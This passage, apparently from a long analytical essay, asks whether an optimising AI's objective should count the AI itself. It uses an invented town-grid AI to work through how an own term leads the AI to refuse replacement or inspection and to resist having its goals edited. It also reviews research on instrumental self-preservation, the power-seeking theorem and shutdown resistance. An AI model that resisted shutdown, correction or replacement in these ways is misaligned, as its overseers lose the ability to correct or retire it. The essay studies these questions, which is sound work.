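# Whether an optimising AI should count itself inside the system it optimises

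## Three ways an AI can be counted in its own objective

An optimising AI chooses its actions to make some number as large as possible. The number may describe something narrow, such as the result of a chess game, or a whole system, such as the total welfare of a population or the degree of order in a network. When it describes a whole system, the AI is usually part of that system, because it runs on computers that take up space and power, and it changes what happens around it. Its designers therefore have to decide whether the number should cover the AI too. The decision matters for safety because an AI whose goal includes its own condition may gain a reason to resist shutdown. It also matters for ethics because several philosophers take seriously the possibility that an AI could have interests.

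### The score, and the machine inside the system

A *system score* is a number, calculated from the states of a system's parts, that designers tell an AI to raise. Economists have long used one version, the social welfare function. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on goals for AI systems, explains that this function scores each choice open to a society by how desirable it is, and the choice with the highest score is by definition the one to adopt. In the simplest case, the score is a sum, for instance of everybody's consumption. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on how the worst-off member fares. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines several such rules into one formula with two parameters, one for aversion to inequality and one for how much population size counts. It warns that even an AI devoted to human well-being will have parameter settings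 that some people reject.

Most of this dispute is about how to combine people's utilities, but someone must first decide whose utilities to include. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) starts from a society of N members, each with a utility function, and cites a theorem about rules for ranking social states. Suppose a rule works for any set of utilities, ignores irrelevant alternatives, and ranks one state above another whenever every member prefers it. Given a further condition on which comparisons between people the rule may use, there is a function W that turns the N utilities into one number, and a state with a higher W always ranks higher. The theorem takes N as given, so it doesn't settle whether the AI that runs the government is one of the N members. If it is, its entry in W is an *own term*, the part of the system score that depends on the AI's own state or existence.

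It would be easier to leave the AI off the list if it stood outside the system, where much of the standard theory places it. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the standard picture with Alexei, who plays a video game, seeing it through a screen and acting on it through a controller. He can treat himself as fixed because he does not exist in the world he is optimising. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside her environment, so her choice is one more fact about it. She is smaller than her environment and cannot hold a full model of it in her head. Because she is made of the same stuff as everything else, she can alter herself or come to harm.

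AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, is an Alexei. It weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, but AIXI itself is not computable, so it could not exist in any of the worlds it considers. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise Emmy's situation in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the environment as one large computation and the agent as a finite part of it, with an input region, an output region and an internal memory. The environment's own dynamics run the agent. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is always smaller than the world, however much capacity its builders add.

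All of this is ordinary for a real machine. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that the textbook model lets actions affect only the environment, whereas a Mars rover can damage its own computer by driving into a rock. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that agents depend on their environment for resources, and that the environment can spy on them, manipulate them or break them.

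### Cause, cost and beneficiary

The AI is physically part of the system, but "counting the AI" can still refer to at least three different decisions. The grouping below is this report's own, and its labels are not standard terms in the literature.

Counting the AI **as a cause** means giving it a model of the world that includes the AI and the effects of its running. Everitt and colleagues' formalism comes close to letting us include or omit this. In their model, each action both does something in the world and chooses the policy (the rule for picking actions) that the agent will follow next. An "ignorant" forecast assumes that the original policy will keep choosing actions, whatever the agent has done to itself. A "realistic" forecast uses the policy that is actually in place after the change. A rover using the ignorant forecast would plan as if it would still work after wrecking its computer.

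To count the AI **as a cost** is to charge the resources it uses, and the harm it does, to the system score. *Welfare Modeling with AI as Economic Agents* (2025) offers a formula of this type. Put into words, it is:

*welfare = human utility from AI outputs that people approve + gains from collaboration − resources consumed − inequality among humans*

with a weight on each of the last three terms. The AI agents appear in the formula, because the sum runs over every pairing of a human with an AI. But the only utilities in it belong to the humans. The AIs' consumption presumably falls under total resources, so they can lower the score by what they use, and they can raise it only through what they do for people.

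The AI is counted **as a beneficiary** when its own welfare, order or continuation adds to the score, making it one of the N.

Each of these three ways of counting the AI is independent of the others, so there are eight possible combinations. The first concerns the AI's forecasts, and the other two concern its score. An AI might predict its own power consumption accurately while its score ignores power. Another AI's score might deduct its power bill even though its world model leaves out its own computers, in which case the AI could not trace the loss to anything it did. If the score has an own term but the forecasts treat the AI as fixed, that term is the same under every plan and affects no choice. "The objective includes the AI" is therefore nearly useless as a description of a design unless the sense is specified.

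### A town's electricity

The invented example used throughout is an AI that runs a town's electricity supply. Each household gets daily welfare points based on things such as whether its heating and lights worked, and the system score is the sum of those points. On an ordinary day the score is 1,000. If the designers also count the AI as a beneficiary, its functioning adds 10 points.

The 10 points could represent welfare that the AI feels, the good repair of a valuable machine, or nothing outside the code. These cases differ morally, even though the arithmetic is the same.

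In the town, counting the AI as a cause means that its forecasts of household points include the effects of its own running, such as the power its computers draw from the same grid. Counting it as a cost requires a separate penalty only for harm that household points do not measure, such as damage to a river downstream of the power station. If the AI's power use leaves some homes cold, household points fall, so the score already includes that loss.

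### Two kinds of reason, and what "itself" covers

An AI has a *terminal reason* to bring something about if that thing itself adds to its score, and an *instrumental reason* if it helps to achieve something else that does. The extra 10 points give the town's AI a terminal reason to keep functioning. Without them, it may still have an instrumental reason, because households need someone or something to run the grid.

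Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the same distinction in terms of "final" and instrumental value. He argues that designers can build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, but that under a fairly wide range of conditions it will still value survival as a means, because it can do more for its goal if it is around later. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch. Removing an own term therefore removes one reason for self-preservation but may leave this instrumental one.

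The word "itself" is harder to define when an AI is software. A *copy* is another running instance of the same AI. A *subagent* is a separate agent that the AI builds or starts to act for it. A *successor* is a system that takes over the AI's role. Bostrom notes that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so preserving one particular implementation may not matter much to them. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent with an identical twin should reason as if it controlled both bodies. They think the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

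The own term is vague in the same way. It leaves unclear whether a second instance of the town's AI earns a second 10 points, and whether the points pass to next year's replacement. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, list five things that a language model's "I" could refer to: its weights (the trained numbers that define it), the process now running, the whole family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. If the self is the weights, deleting one stored version of a model may destroy it. If the self is the family, the same deletion makes it smaller, and if the self is the goal, nothing is lost provided that something else goes on pursuing that goal. A designer who writes "the AI's continuation" into a score therefore picks one of these meanings, even if unintentionally.

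### The dilemma

Including the AI in the score it optimises may give it a stake in its own survival that competes with the interests of the people it serves. If the score leaves the AI out, it may omit what the AI consumes and damages, and it also omits the AI's own welfare, if the AI has any.

Russell has made the plainest case for leaving the AI out as a beneficiary. In the Scientific American article, he proposes a machine whose purpose is to realise human values, with "no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself". His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* contrasts robots with employees. An employer has to arrange incentives for workers because workers have interests, but a robot has none, and its makers build it for somebody else's benefit. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics include a duty of self-preservation, which Russell thinks is redundant.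 In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he argues that a machine that exists to help people already has reason to keep itself in working order for as long as that helps them. If he is right, including a term for the AI itself in the objective adds nothing useful to that instrumental reason.

The argument depends on robots having no interests, and that premise is disputable. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers an AI called Antony and argues that he merits moral consideration on two independent grounds. He may plausibly turn out to have the capacity for consciousness, and on several theories still under debate he would qualify without it, through his desires, his agency or his potential to perfect his capacities. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) surveys a small field of research on AI welfare, including a 2024 report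 by Long and colleagues that found a realistic possibility of conscious or robustly agentic systems in the near future. Nobody has shown that any present system has a welfare to count. Still, Russell himself told the interviewer that if machines really had subjective experience, there would be a real problem, perhaps bad enough to rule out the whole enterprise. He was also uneasy about building AIs that are happy whenever humans get what they want, which he compared to drugging a person into contented servitude.

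*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) avoids the question of moral status. It argues that welfare-like states in an AI, if they exist, affect how it behaves, so a developer who tracks them can better predict when an otherwise well-behaved model will act badly. This is a good reason to count such states as causes of behaviour, but it doesn't support adding them to the score the AI optimises.

Separating the three senses narrows the dilemma, because counting the AI as a beneficiary is what gives it a terminal stake in its survival, while leaving it out as a cause or a cost is what blinds it to its side effects. A designer could in principle count the AI as a cause and a cost but not as a beneficiary. It is uncertain whether this would work in practice. The AI would still have an instrumental reason to survive, and if Antony's defenders are right, refusing to count it as a beneficiary is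 itself a wrong.

### What can count as evidence

Theoretical arguments, such as Bostrom's, can establish what follows if an agent fits a certain description, but not that any existing system fits it. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this gap, saying that in most cases they are not trying to draw direct lines from their puzzles to specific failures of AI systems. Simulations put an agent in a small artificial world, where an experimenter can change what the score covers and keep everything else the same. A result there shows that an effect can happen in a designed world, but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

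Tests on language models are closer to systems that people use, but their results are easy to overstate. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) show a model the same comparison of an old and a new system twice. They tell it once that it is the old system, facing replacement, and once that it is the new system, which would take over. The new system is always better on average, by up to five percentage points. They count the cases in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old one and switching when it plays the new one. Declining the upgrade both times does not count, since the gain may be too small to justify switching. The measure therefore captures choices that depend on the role, and "self" refers to an assigned identity, with no claim about consciousness. A high rate might reflect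 something like a stake in survival, but it might equally reflect a tendency to argue for whichever side the model is assigned. Hao and Ho instead train models on statements about what "I" refers to, with every preference and value judgement filtered out, and then observe which deletions the models reject. This can show that a self-description causes a choice in a test scenario, but it does not show what an AI in charge of a real grid would do.

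Incidents with deployed systems are real events, but their causes are usually hard to disentangle. Developers' published rules show what a company asks of its models, and although the models may not comply, the wording can still be revealing. Hao and Ho report that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out rules for its models' behaviour, bars the assistant from pursuing self-preservation, or accumulating computing power and other resources, as ends in themselves. Read literally, this does not mention pursuing them as a means to some other goal. Hao and Ho add that the document never specifies what entity the "self" is.

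## What follows when the AI's own welfare or survival adds to the score

An AI that optimises a system score decides whether to let an engineer switch it off by comparing two totals. Let *E* stand for the points that everyone else gets, and *a* for the own term, which the AI earns while it runs and loses when it stops. Then:

*value of staying on − value of being off = (E if on − E if off) + a*

The part in brackets, the difference the AI makes to everyone else, gives it an instrumental reason to persist, and the own term gives it a terminal one. Suppose nobody else in the town can run the grid, and households would fall from 1,000 points a day to 400 without the AI. The AI then has 610 points' worth of reason to stay on, and 600 of them would remain if the designers deleted the own term.

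So the term for the AI's own welfare or survival hardly matters while the AI is indispensable. It matters once somebody else could do the job, because the bracketed quantity then shrinks or turns negative while *a* stays the same.

### When a better controller comes along

Engineers offer to replace the town's AI with a simple controller that nobody counts as a beneficiary. Households get 1,000 points a day under the AI and would get 1,005 under the controller. An AI that counts only the households' points accepts replacement. If it also counts 10 points a day for itself, staying scores 1,010, so it refuses and households forgo 5 points a day.

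If the new controller is another AI of the same kind, and just as good for households, the outcome depends on how the designers worded the own term. If any working AI controller earns the 10 points, replacement is worth 1,015 and the AI accepts. If the term is indexical, so that only this particular AI earns them, replacement is still worth 1,005 and the AI refuses.

| Who counts, besides the households | AI stays | Successor takes over | The AI's choice |
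|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 1,005 | Accepts |
| Any AI controller, but the successor is a plain program | 1,010 | 1,005 | Refuses |
| Any AI controller, and the successor is one | 1,010 | 1,015 | Accepts |
| This AI only, whatever the successor is | 1,010 | 1,005 | Refuses |

"Any such system counts" and "I count" therefore give the AI different incentives, although both make it a beneficiary. Even the impartial rule, "any such system counts", distorts choices. If the town's AI had to choose between the plain controller, which scores 1,005, and a clumsier AI under which households get 998, it would pick the clumsier AI, because that AI's own 10 points raise the total to 1,008. It would also gain from running more copies of itself if each copy earned 10 points.

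An own term can also lead an AI to refuse an inspection. Engineers might want to switch the AI off for a day to check for a fault, while a backup keeps the households' score at 1,000. There is a 1% chance of a fault that would lower that score by 500 points, so finding and fixing it is worth 5 points on average. Without an own term, the AI agrees. With an own term worth 10 points a day, it refuses, because it would lose 10 points to gain 5. It could still agree if the fault also threatened its own future, since a 1% chance of losing a thousand days at 10 points each is an average loss of 100 points.

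A cap on the points the AI can add for its own welfare or survival also limits the damage to households. If the cap is 10 points a day, an AI that forecasts correctly will never choose a plan that leaves households more than 10 points a day worse off than the best available plan would.

Designers who regret including the own term may have trouble removing it. Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Setting the own term to zero would make an AI that refuses the plain controller accept it. That edit would lower the AI's score, as presently defined, by 5 points a day.

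### Sums, averages, the worst-off member and order

These results hold when the system score is a sum. Suppose instead it is an average, and the town has 100 households with 10 points each. An AI with 10 points leaves the average at 10, so it accepts the plain controller, which would raise the household average to 10.05. An AI with 20 points raises the average to about 10.10, so it refuses the controller. An AI with 5 points lowers the average to about 9.95, so it has a terminal reason to disappear.

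Those figures are based on removing an AI from the list of members when it stops running. If it stays on the list with zero points, the total is always divided by 101, so maximising the average leads to the same choices as maximising the sum.

Under a Rawlsian score, which depends only on the worst-off member, it matters even more whether a stopped AI stays on the list of members. Suppose the poorest household has 6 points and the AI has 10. While the AI runs, its points don't affect the score. If a stopped AI stays on the list at zero, switching it off lowers the score from 6 to 0, and nothing the engineers do for households can raise it. If a stopped AI drops off the list, switching it off leaves the score at 6. But if the AI is the worst-off member, at 4 points, the only ways to raise the score are to improve the AI's condition or to take it off the list.

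If the score measures order, the AI's own condition can add to it even if nobody assumes the AI has welfare. For example, the score could be the share of the system's parts that are in their specified state. The grid has 1,000 parts, and the AI's computers have 9,000 memory blocks, all in their specified state. With a fifth of the grid broken, the score is still 98%, mostly because of the AI's own memory. Repairing everything the town depends on would add only two percentage points. Designers who use a measure like this count the AI as a beneficiary unless they exclude it.

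### A beneficiary that outweighs everyone else

A fixed 10 points keeps the AI's claim small. The standard warning about a claim that can grow is Robert Nozick's "utility monster", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a being that gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism would apparently require people to keep making these sacrifices, which Nozick took as an objection to the theory.

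Suppose each extra unit of electricity in the town is worth 1 point to a household and 3 points to the AI. An AI that maximises the sum will send power to its own computers until the homes have none left or its own gains diminish. A human planner with the same score would make the same choice, so the AI needs no special attachment to itself to do this. A Rawlsian score avoids this result because extra points for the best-off member don't change it.

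In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021) argue that digital minds might be "super-beneficiaries", meaning beings that turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do. A digital mind might run faster and so fit more experience into an hour. It might be cheaper to maintain or capable of more intense pleasure, and it could reproduce very quickly.

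"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" doesn't conclude that humans must hand everything over to super-beneficiaries, beings that gain far more welfare from resources than humans do. It considers a split in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would find this nearly as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it nearly as good as having everything themselves, but only if the total is large enough, which it isn't in a town short of electricity on a winter evening.

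### Staying on as a means

The AI safety literature discussed the instrumental reason for an AI to persist before it raised most of the worries about including the AI's own welfare or survival in its objective. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced systems will come to approximate rational economic behaviour, and that a rational system will protect itself unless its designers take care to prevent it. His example was a chess-playing robot, which can't do its job while it is off, just as Russell's robot can't fetch coffee. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complained that audience members at his lectures angrily disputed this argument, though his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends.

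Self-protection was one of several "drives" in the 2008 paper. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, lists the others as becoming more efficient, guarding the goal against change, and acquiring resources. Bostrom points out that "drive" suggests a psychological urge, and that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out tax returns, though doing so helps with most of their aims. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* uses "unintended instrumental actions" instead. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a drive as a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it, which leaves designers some room to intervene.

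The chess robot is a less pure case of instrumental reasoning than it looks. In the 2013 version, its utility function rewards winning as many games as possible, and on the natural reading only its own wins count. The robot therefore gains nothing if a stronger one replaces it. If its designers had instead rewarded good chess by any machine, it would have an instrumental reason to let the stronger robot replace it. An instruction can thus contain an unintended indexical term, one that refers to the AI itself, because it describes the goal as something the AI does.

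### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of the informal argument. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects the most reward. The model represents shutdown as a state the agent can never leave.

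A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose that an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, including shutdown, and that it cares only about its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. Shutdown gets the top reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy avoids shutdown. Avoiding shutdown is usually optimal because three of the four states keep the agent running, not because anyone designed the rewards to favour survival.

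The general theorem compares two sets of options, where the larger set "contains a copy" of the smaller. This means that swapping the labels on some pairs of states makes every course of events in the smaller set match one in the larger. If a reward function makes the smaller set better, swapping its rewards in the same way produces one that makes the larger set better. So among all the rearrangements of a reward function, those that make the smaller set better can never be a majority. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

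Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state. In words:

*power = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average, over possible reward functions, of (best value achievable from the state − the state's own reward)*

Here γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If each state's reward is an independent draw, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. By the same reasoning, most reward functions in the video game Pac-Man favour not running straight into a ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

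An own term adds the same amount to every state except shutdown. With an own term of 2 in the four-state case, shutdown is never the best option, because even when it scores 4, the state that would have scored 3 now scores 5. The theorem holds without an own term, but adding one can remove the minority of cases in which the agent would have let itself be switched off.

Turner and colleagues note that their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments, whereas trained systems rarely act optimally and seldom see their whole environment. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend this work, arguing that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But it leaves open whether today's most advanced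 systems represent shutdown as undesirable, and it notes Turner's argument that trained policies don't optimise reward.

### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, without favouring any outcome. In any one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of two acts.

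Some biases appear when Sia has three or more acts to choose from. Under a further assumption about how her desires are distributed, she leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The lean can be slight. In one illustration, the three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. In sequences of decisions, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping her desires unchanged and one towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, because a novel and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by living than by dying.

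Deletion leaves an agent no later choices, so the bias towards more choices that Gallow describes should often favour staying on. He accepts that this bias and self-preservation can overlap in particular decisions, and his disagreement with Turner and colleagues is about how much the overlap can predict. In a later clarification, he adds that Sia can have desires about worlds in which she no longer exists, so her goal can be achieved without her. The town's AI is this kind of agent when its score has no term for its own welfare or survival, since it ranks a day under the plain controller above a day under itself.

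Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more concerned with the step from self-preservation to catastrophe. He notes that money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He says an argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs will want power so much that they accept disempowering humanity to get it. In his view, Turner and colleagues' results support at most a claim about resisting shutdown, which mainly helps explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already seeking such power.

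He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go there, engineers have an easy fix. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is also a poor guide to how it would treat shutdown.

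A practical version of Dreamland is possible when the score includes a term for the AI's own welfare or survival. Suppose the town's AI earns its 10 points whenever it runs, whether or not it controls the grid. Engineers could install the plain controller and keep the AI running on an isolated computer. That plan is worth 1,015 points, minus the points households lose by supplying the AI's electricity, and the AI accepts it if that loss is below 5 points. If the AI earns the 10 points only while it controls the grid, moving it to the isolated computer scores no higher than deleting it.

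Thorstad's best objection is that an agent maximises the values it has, not rearrangements of them. I think this objection is sound on the theorem's own terms.

Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would be a robber, but it isn't luck that he has them the right way round, and lengthening the list of possible crimes wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. Training likewise doesn't assign rewards at random. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. How reassuring this is depends on how reliably training produces the intended goals. Thorstad's evidence on that point includes a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a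 model would do as an agent.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models an agent moving through a decision tree, with its final goals drawn at random, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants, so the claim may have little predictive value. It has more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the more basic difficulty that anyone making such an argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

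The dispute over whether AIs will seek power and survival as a means to other goals is about agents whose goals are unknown. Designers who add the AI's own welfare or survival to the score know that they have done so, and this gives the AI a reason to preserve itself as an end, whoever is right about power. The dispute does affect how much designers gain by leaving that term out. If the critics are right and the instrumental pressure is weak, leaving it out removes most of the AI's reason to resist shutdown. If Omohundro is right, it may remove only the smaller part of that reason.

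An AI could also come to act as if its own survival added to the score, even if its designers never wrote that in. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that a system trained to imitate people might pick up human instincts for self-preservation, and that some operators may build self-preserving systems on purpose. Chin argues that self-preservation caused by incentives calls for changes to the agent's goals, information, permitted actions and supervision, whereas an inner motive would call for some restraint on the agent's internal state. Chin reads recent tests in which some models resisted shutdown as evidence of incentives, not a survival drive.

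### Whether the AI ought to count

If the AI has welfare, a score that omits it is wrong by utilitarian standards. John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that a person choosing between their own happiness and other people's should be as impartial as a benevolent spectator. This rules out giving oneself either extra weight or no weight. If the town AI's 10 points stand for real well-being, installing the plain controller destroys 10 points of welfare to gain 5, and a utilitarian with no stake would also refuse to install it. If the 10 points don't stand for any well-being, refusing deprives households of 5 points a day for no benefit.

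Nobody can currently settle whether the AI's welfare is real, but a designer could multiply the term for that welfare by the probability that it is. At a probability of 10%, the AI counts for 1 point and accepts the plain controller, which scores 1,005 against 1,001. It refuses only if the probability is above one half. This discount doesn't solve the problem of a utility monster, though, because a small chance of an enormous benefit can still dominate the sum.

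The utilitarian argument supports including the AI's welfare in the score only if it gets the same weight as anyone else's. If a successor would have the same welfare and households would do better, replacing the AI raises the total, which doesn't depend on which of the two is running. People who think individuals are not replaceable will object to deleting the first AI. Their objection gives the engineers a reason not to delete it, but it doesn't follow that they should build the AI to put its own survival above that of an equal.

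Ordinary morality also treats the agent differently from everybody else. Theodore Sider, in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice* (1993), tried to capture the common view that people may give up a larger good of their own for a smaller good to someone else. On the theory he sets out, an act is permissible unless some alternative would produce both more utility overall and more utility for others. In the town example, this permits the AI either to stay or to step aside. Stepping aside is better for others (1,005 against 1,000), and staying is better overall (1,010 against 1,005). If the AI's own term were 3 points instead of 10, stepping aside would be better on both counts, and staying would be wrong.

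Sider's rule shows how an AI could leave its own welfare out of its decisions without anyone denying that its welfare matters, but it doesn't show that designers may make that choice for it. A person's sacrifice is acceptable partly because she could have kept the benefit she gave up, and an AI built to ignore its own interests never had that option.

An AI that estimates its own welfare also has a conflict of interest, because it can raise the score by raising the estimate, which is much easier than repairing a power line. A town council, say, could set the AI's own term at 10 points and bar the AI from revising it. The AI could then no longer inflate that term, but it would still forecast how households would fare under a rival controller. A forecast that slipped from 1,005 to 999 would protect its position just as well. The council has its own interests too, since it pays for the electricity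 and a weight of zero is the cheapest it could choose.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025), in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, observe that many safety measures, including confinement, surveillance, deception and alteration of the subject's mind, would raise serious ethical questions if people applied them to humans or animals. They find a moderately strong tension between safety and welfare, and recommend looking for measures that serve both while preparing for cases where none exists. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* is more pessimistic, arguing that if developers create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. The two aims do have some common ground. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* defends tracking welfare-like states on safety grounds, and this tracking would also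 give developers evidence of whether the AI is doing badly.

In the town, retiring the AI to an isolated computer would serve both the households and the AI if the computer's electricity were cheap enough. But if the AI's own part of the score depends on its controlling the grid, the engineers would have to override the AI or leave households worse off.

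## What follows when the AI is left out

Removing the term in the objective that values the AI itself takes away its reason to survive for its own sake, but designers who "leave the AI out" often leave out more than that term. If they omit the AI from its own model of the world, it will forecast badly. They may also omit the burdens it places on the system from the objective, in which case it can make things worse even with perfect forecasts. Fixing one of these omissions does little to fix the other.

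### An agent with no place in its own world

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is the purest case of an AI missing from its own world model. The worlds it weighs are computer programs. Shorter programs start with more weight, each extra bit of length halving it, and AIXI drops any program that contradicts what it has seen. It then picks the action with the highest value, where:

*value of an action = sum, over the programs that fit the history, of 2^(−length in bits) × the reward the program predicts under AIXI's best plan*

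Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and returns observations and rewards, but no part of it represents the machine that chooses the actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, an agent that assumes nothing in the environment can affect its policy. One of its programs might describe a laboratory in full, including the computer that chooses the actions, and AIXI would still treat that computer as an ordinary part of the environment. Designers cannot add a program that represents AIXI to its list, because AIXI is not computable.

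The usual illustration is the "anvil problem". Suppose an anvil hangs over AIXI's computer and AIXI can cut the rope. It can predict that the computer will be crushed but cannot represent that its own choices come from that computer, so it may cut the rope to see what happens. More generally, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) argues that an agent blind to outside changes to its hardware or memory may tend towards very risky behaviour. The paper adds that AIXI cannot, even in principle, predict that people will update its code.

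AIXI does have a crude notion of death, however. Some of its programs stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero, although its designers never specified that reward. An ideal agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards run from 0 to 1, but seek it if its designers shift the same rewards to run from −1 to 0.

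This result suggests that deleting the own term is not enough. Suppose the town's AI receives the household score each day as a reward and, like AIXI, adds up only the rewards it will receive. Once it is off it receives nothing, so it values replacement by the plain controller at 0, even though households would get 1,005. In effect, it has an indexical own term worth the town's entire score. If the council reported the score as a shortfall from perfect service, say −50 a day, the same AI would prefer to be off. To avoid both results, the score has to cover what happens to the households whether or not the AI is there to observe it.

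AIXI also becomes overconfident about its safety. Suppose an agent that learns as AIXI does thinks it equally likely that its surroundings are safe or that they carry a 10% daily risk of death. On the first day, it puts its chance of dying that day at 5%. After it has survived 50 days, its estimate of the daily risk is about 0.05%, even if the true risk is still 10%. Only about one agent in 200 would survive that long in the dangerous surroundings, but every survivor would make the same mistake. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate falls to zero along its actual history, whatever the true risk. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried would be fatal, so it might leave the rope alone if its experience suggested that cutting ropes ends the rewards. But it could never reach that conclusion by reasoning that the anvil would land on the computer running it. Partial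 damage is worse, because AIXI plans on the assumption that it will keep choosing well.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges the resulting future by its current goals. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. The program would use the bug if it judged the future by the goals it would have afterwards, but not if it judged by its current goal, because it would see that its later self would stop trying to win at chess.

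Counting the AI as a cause therefore has a drawback, because the same kind of forecast that lets a Mars rover avoid rocks also lets Russell's coffee robot predict what its off switch does. An AI that doesn't know which computer it runs on has no instrumental reason to guard that computer.

### Putting the agent back

Orseau and Ring remove the wall between agent and environment in two steps. Their space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory inside the environment, which can rewrite both, but an infinitely powerful outside device still does its computing. Their space-time-embedded agent loses that device as well. The environment computes it, so it can never have more speed or memory than the world supplies. Their equation for its value no longer mentions actions. In words:

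*value of the history so far = sum, over the states the agent might be in next, of that state's probability × (discounted utility with that state added + value from there on)*

The designers choose only the agent's first state, within a limit on its length, and the best agent is the first state with the highest value. After that, the agent's "choices" are just the result of the environment's laws acting on the bits in that state. The formalism does not require the agent to think about itself, but the best agent does so to the extent that it raises the agent's value.

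Orseau and Ring's illustrations, set in the Game of Life, happen to include both an own term and a system score. One utility function equals 1 for as long as a particular pattern of cells, the agent's "heart", survives collisions with other patterns, so it consists entirely of an own term. Another is a system score, which counts all the live cells on the grid and gives the agent's cells the same weight as any others. An agent with that score should let itself dissolve if more cells would live as a result.

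Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach assumes a kind of super-intelligent designer who surveys reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it, whereas an embedded agent has to work out how to think from inside it. Wyeth and Hutter object that the most extreme version assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. Both objections seem right if the equation is meant as a recipe for building an agent. It works better as a statement of what designers are judging when they compare agents, and it shows that the agent's computing itself affects the environment.

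In "Embedded Agency", Demski and Garrabrant survey obstacles rather than offer a rival formalism. Several of these obstacles appear only once the agent is in its own model. One is that a map can change the territory. They imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road, whose builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route.

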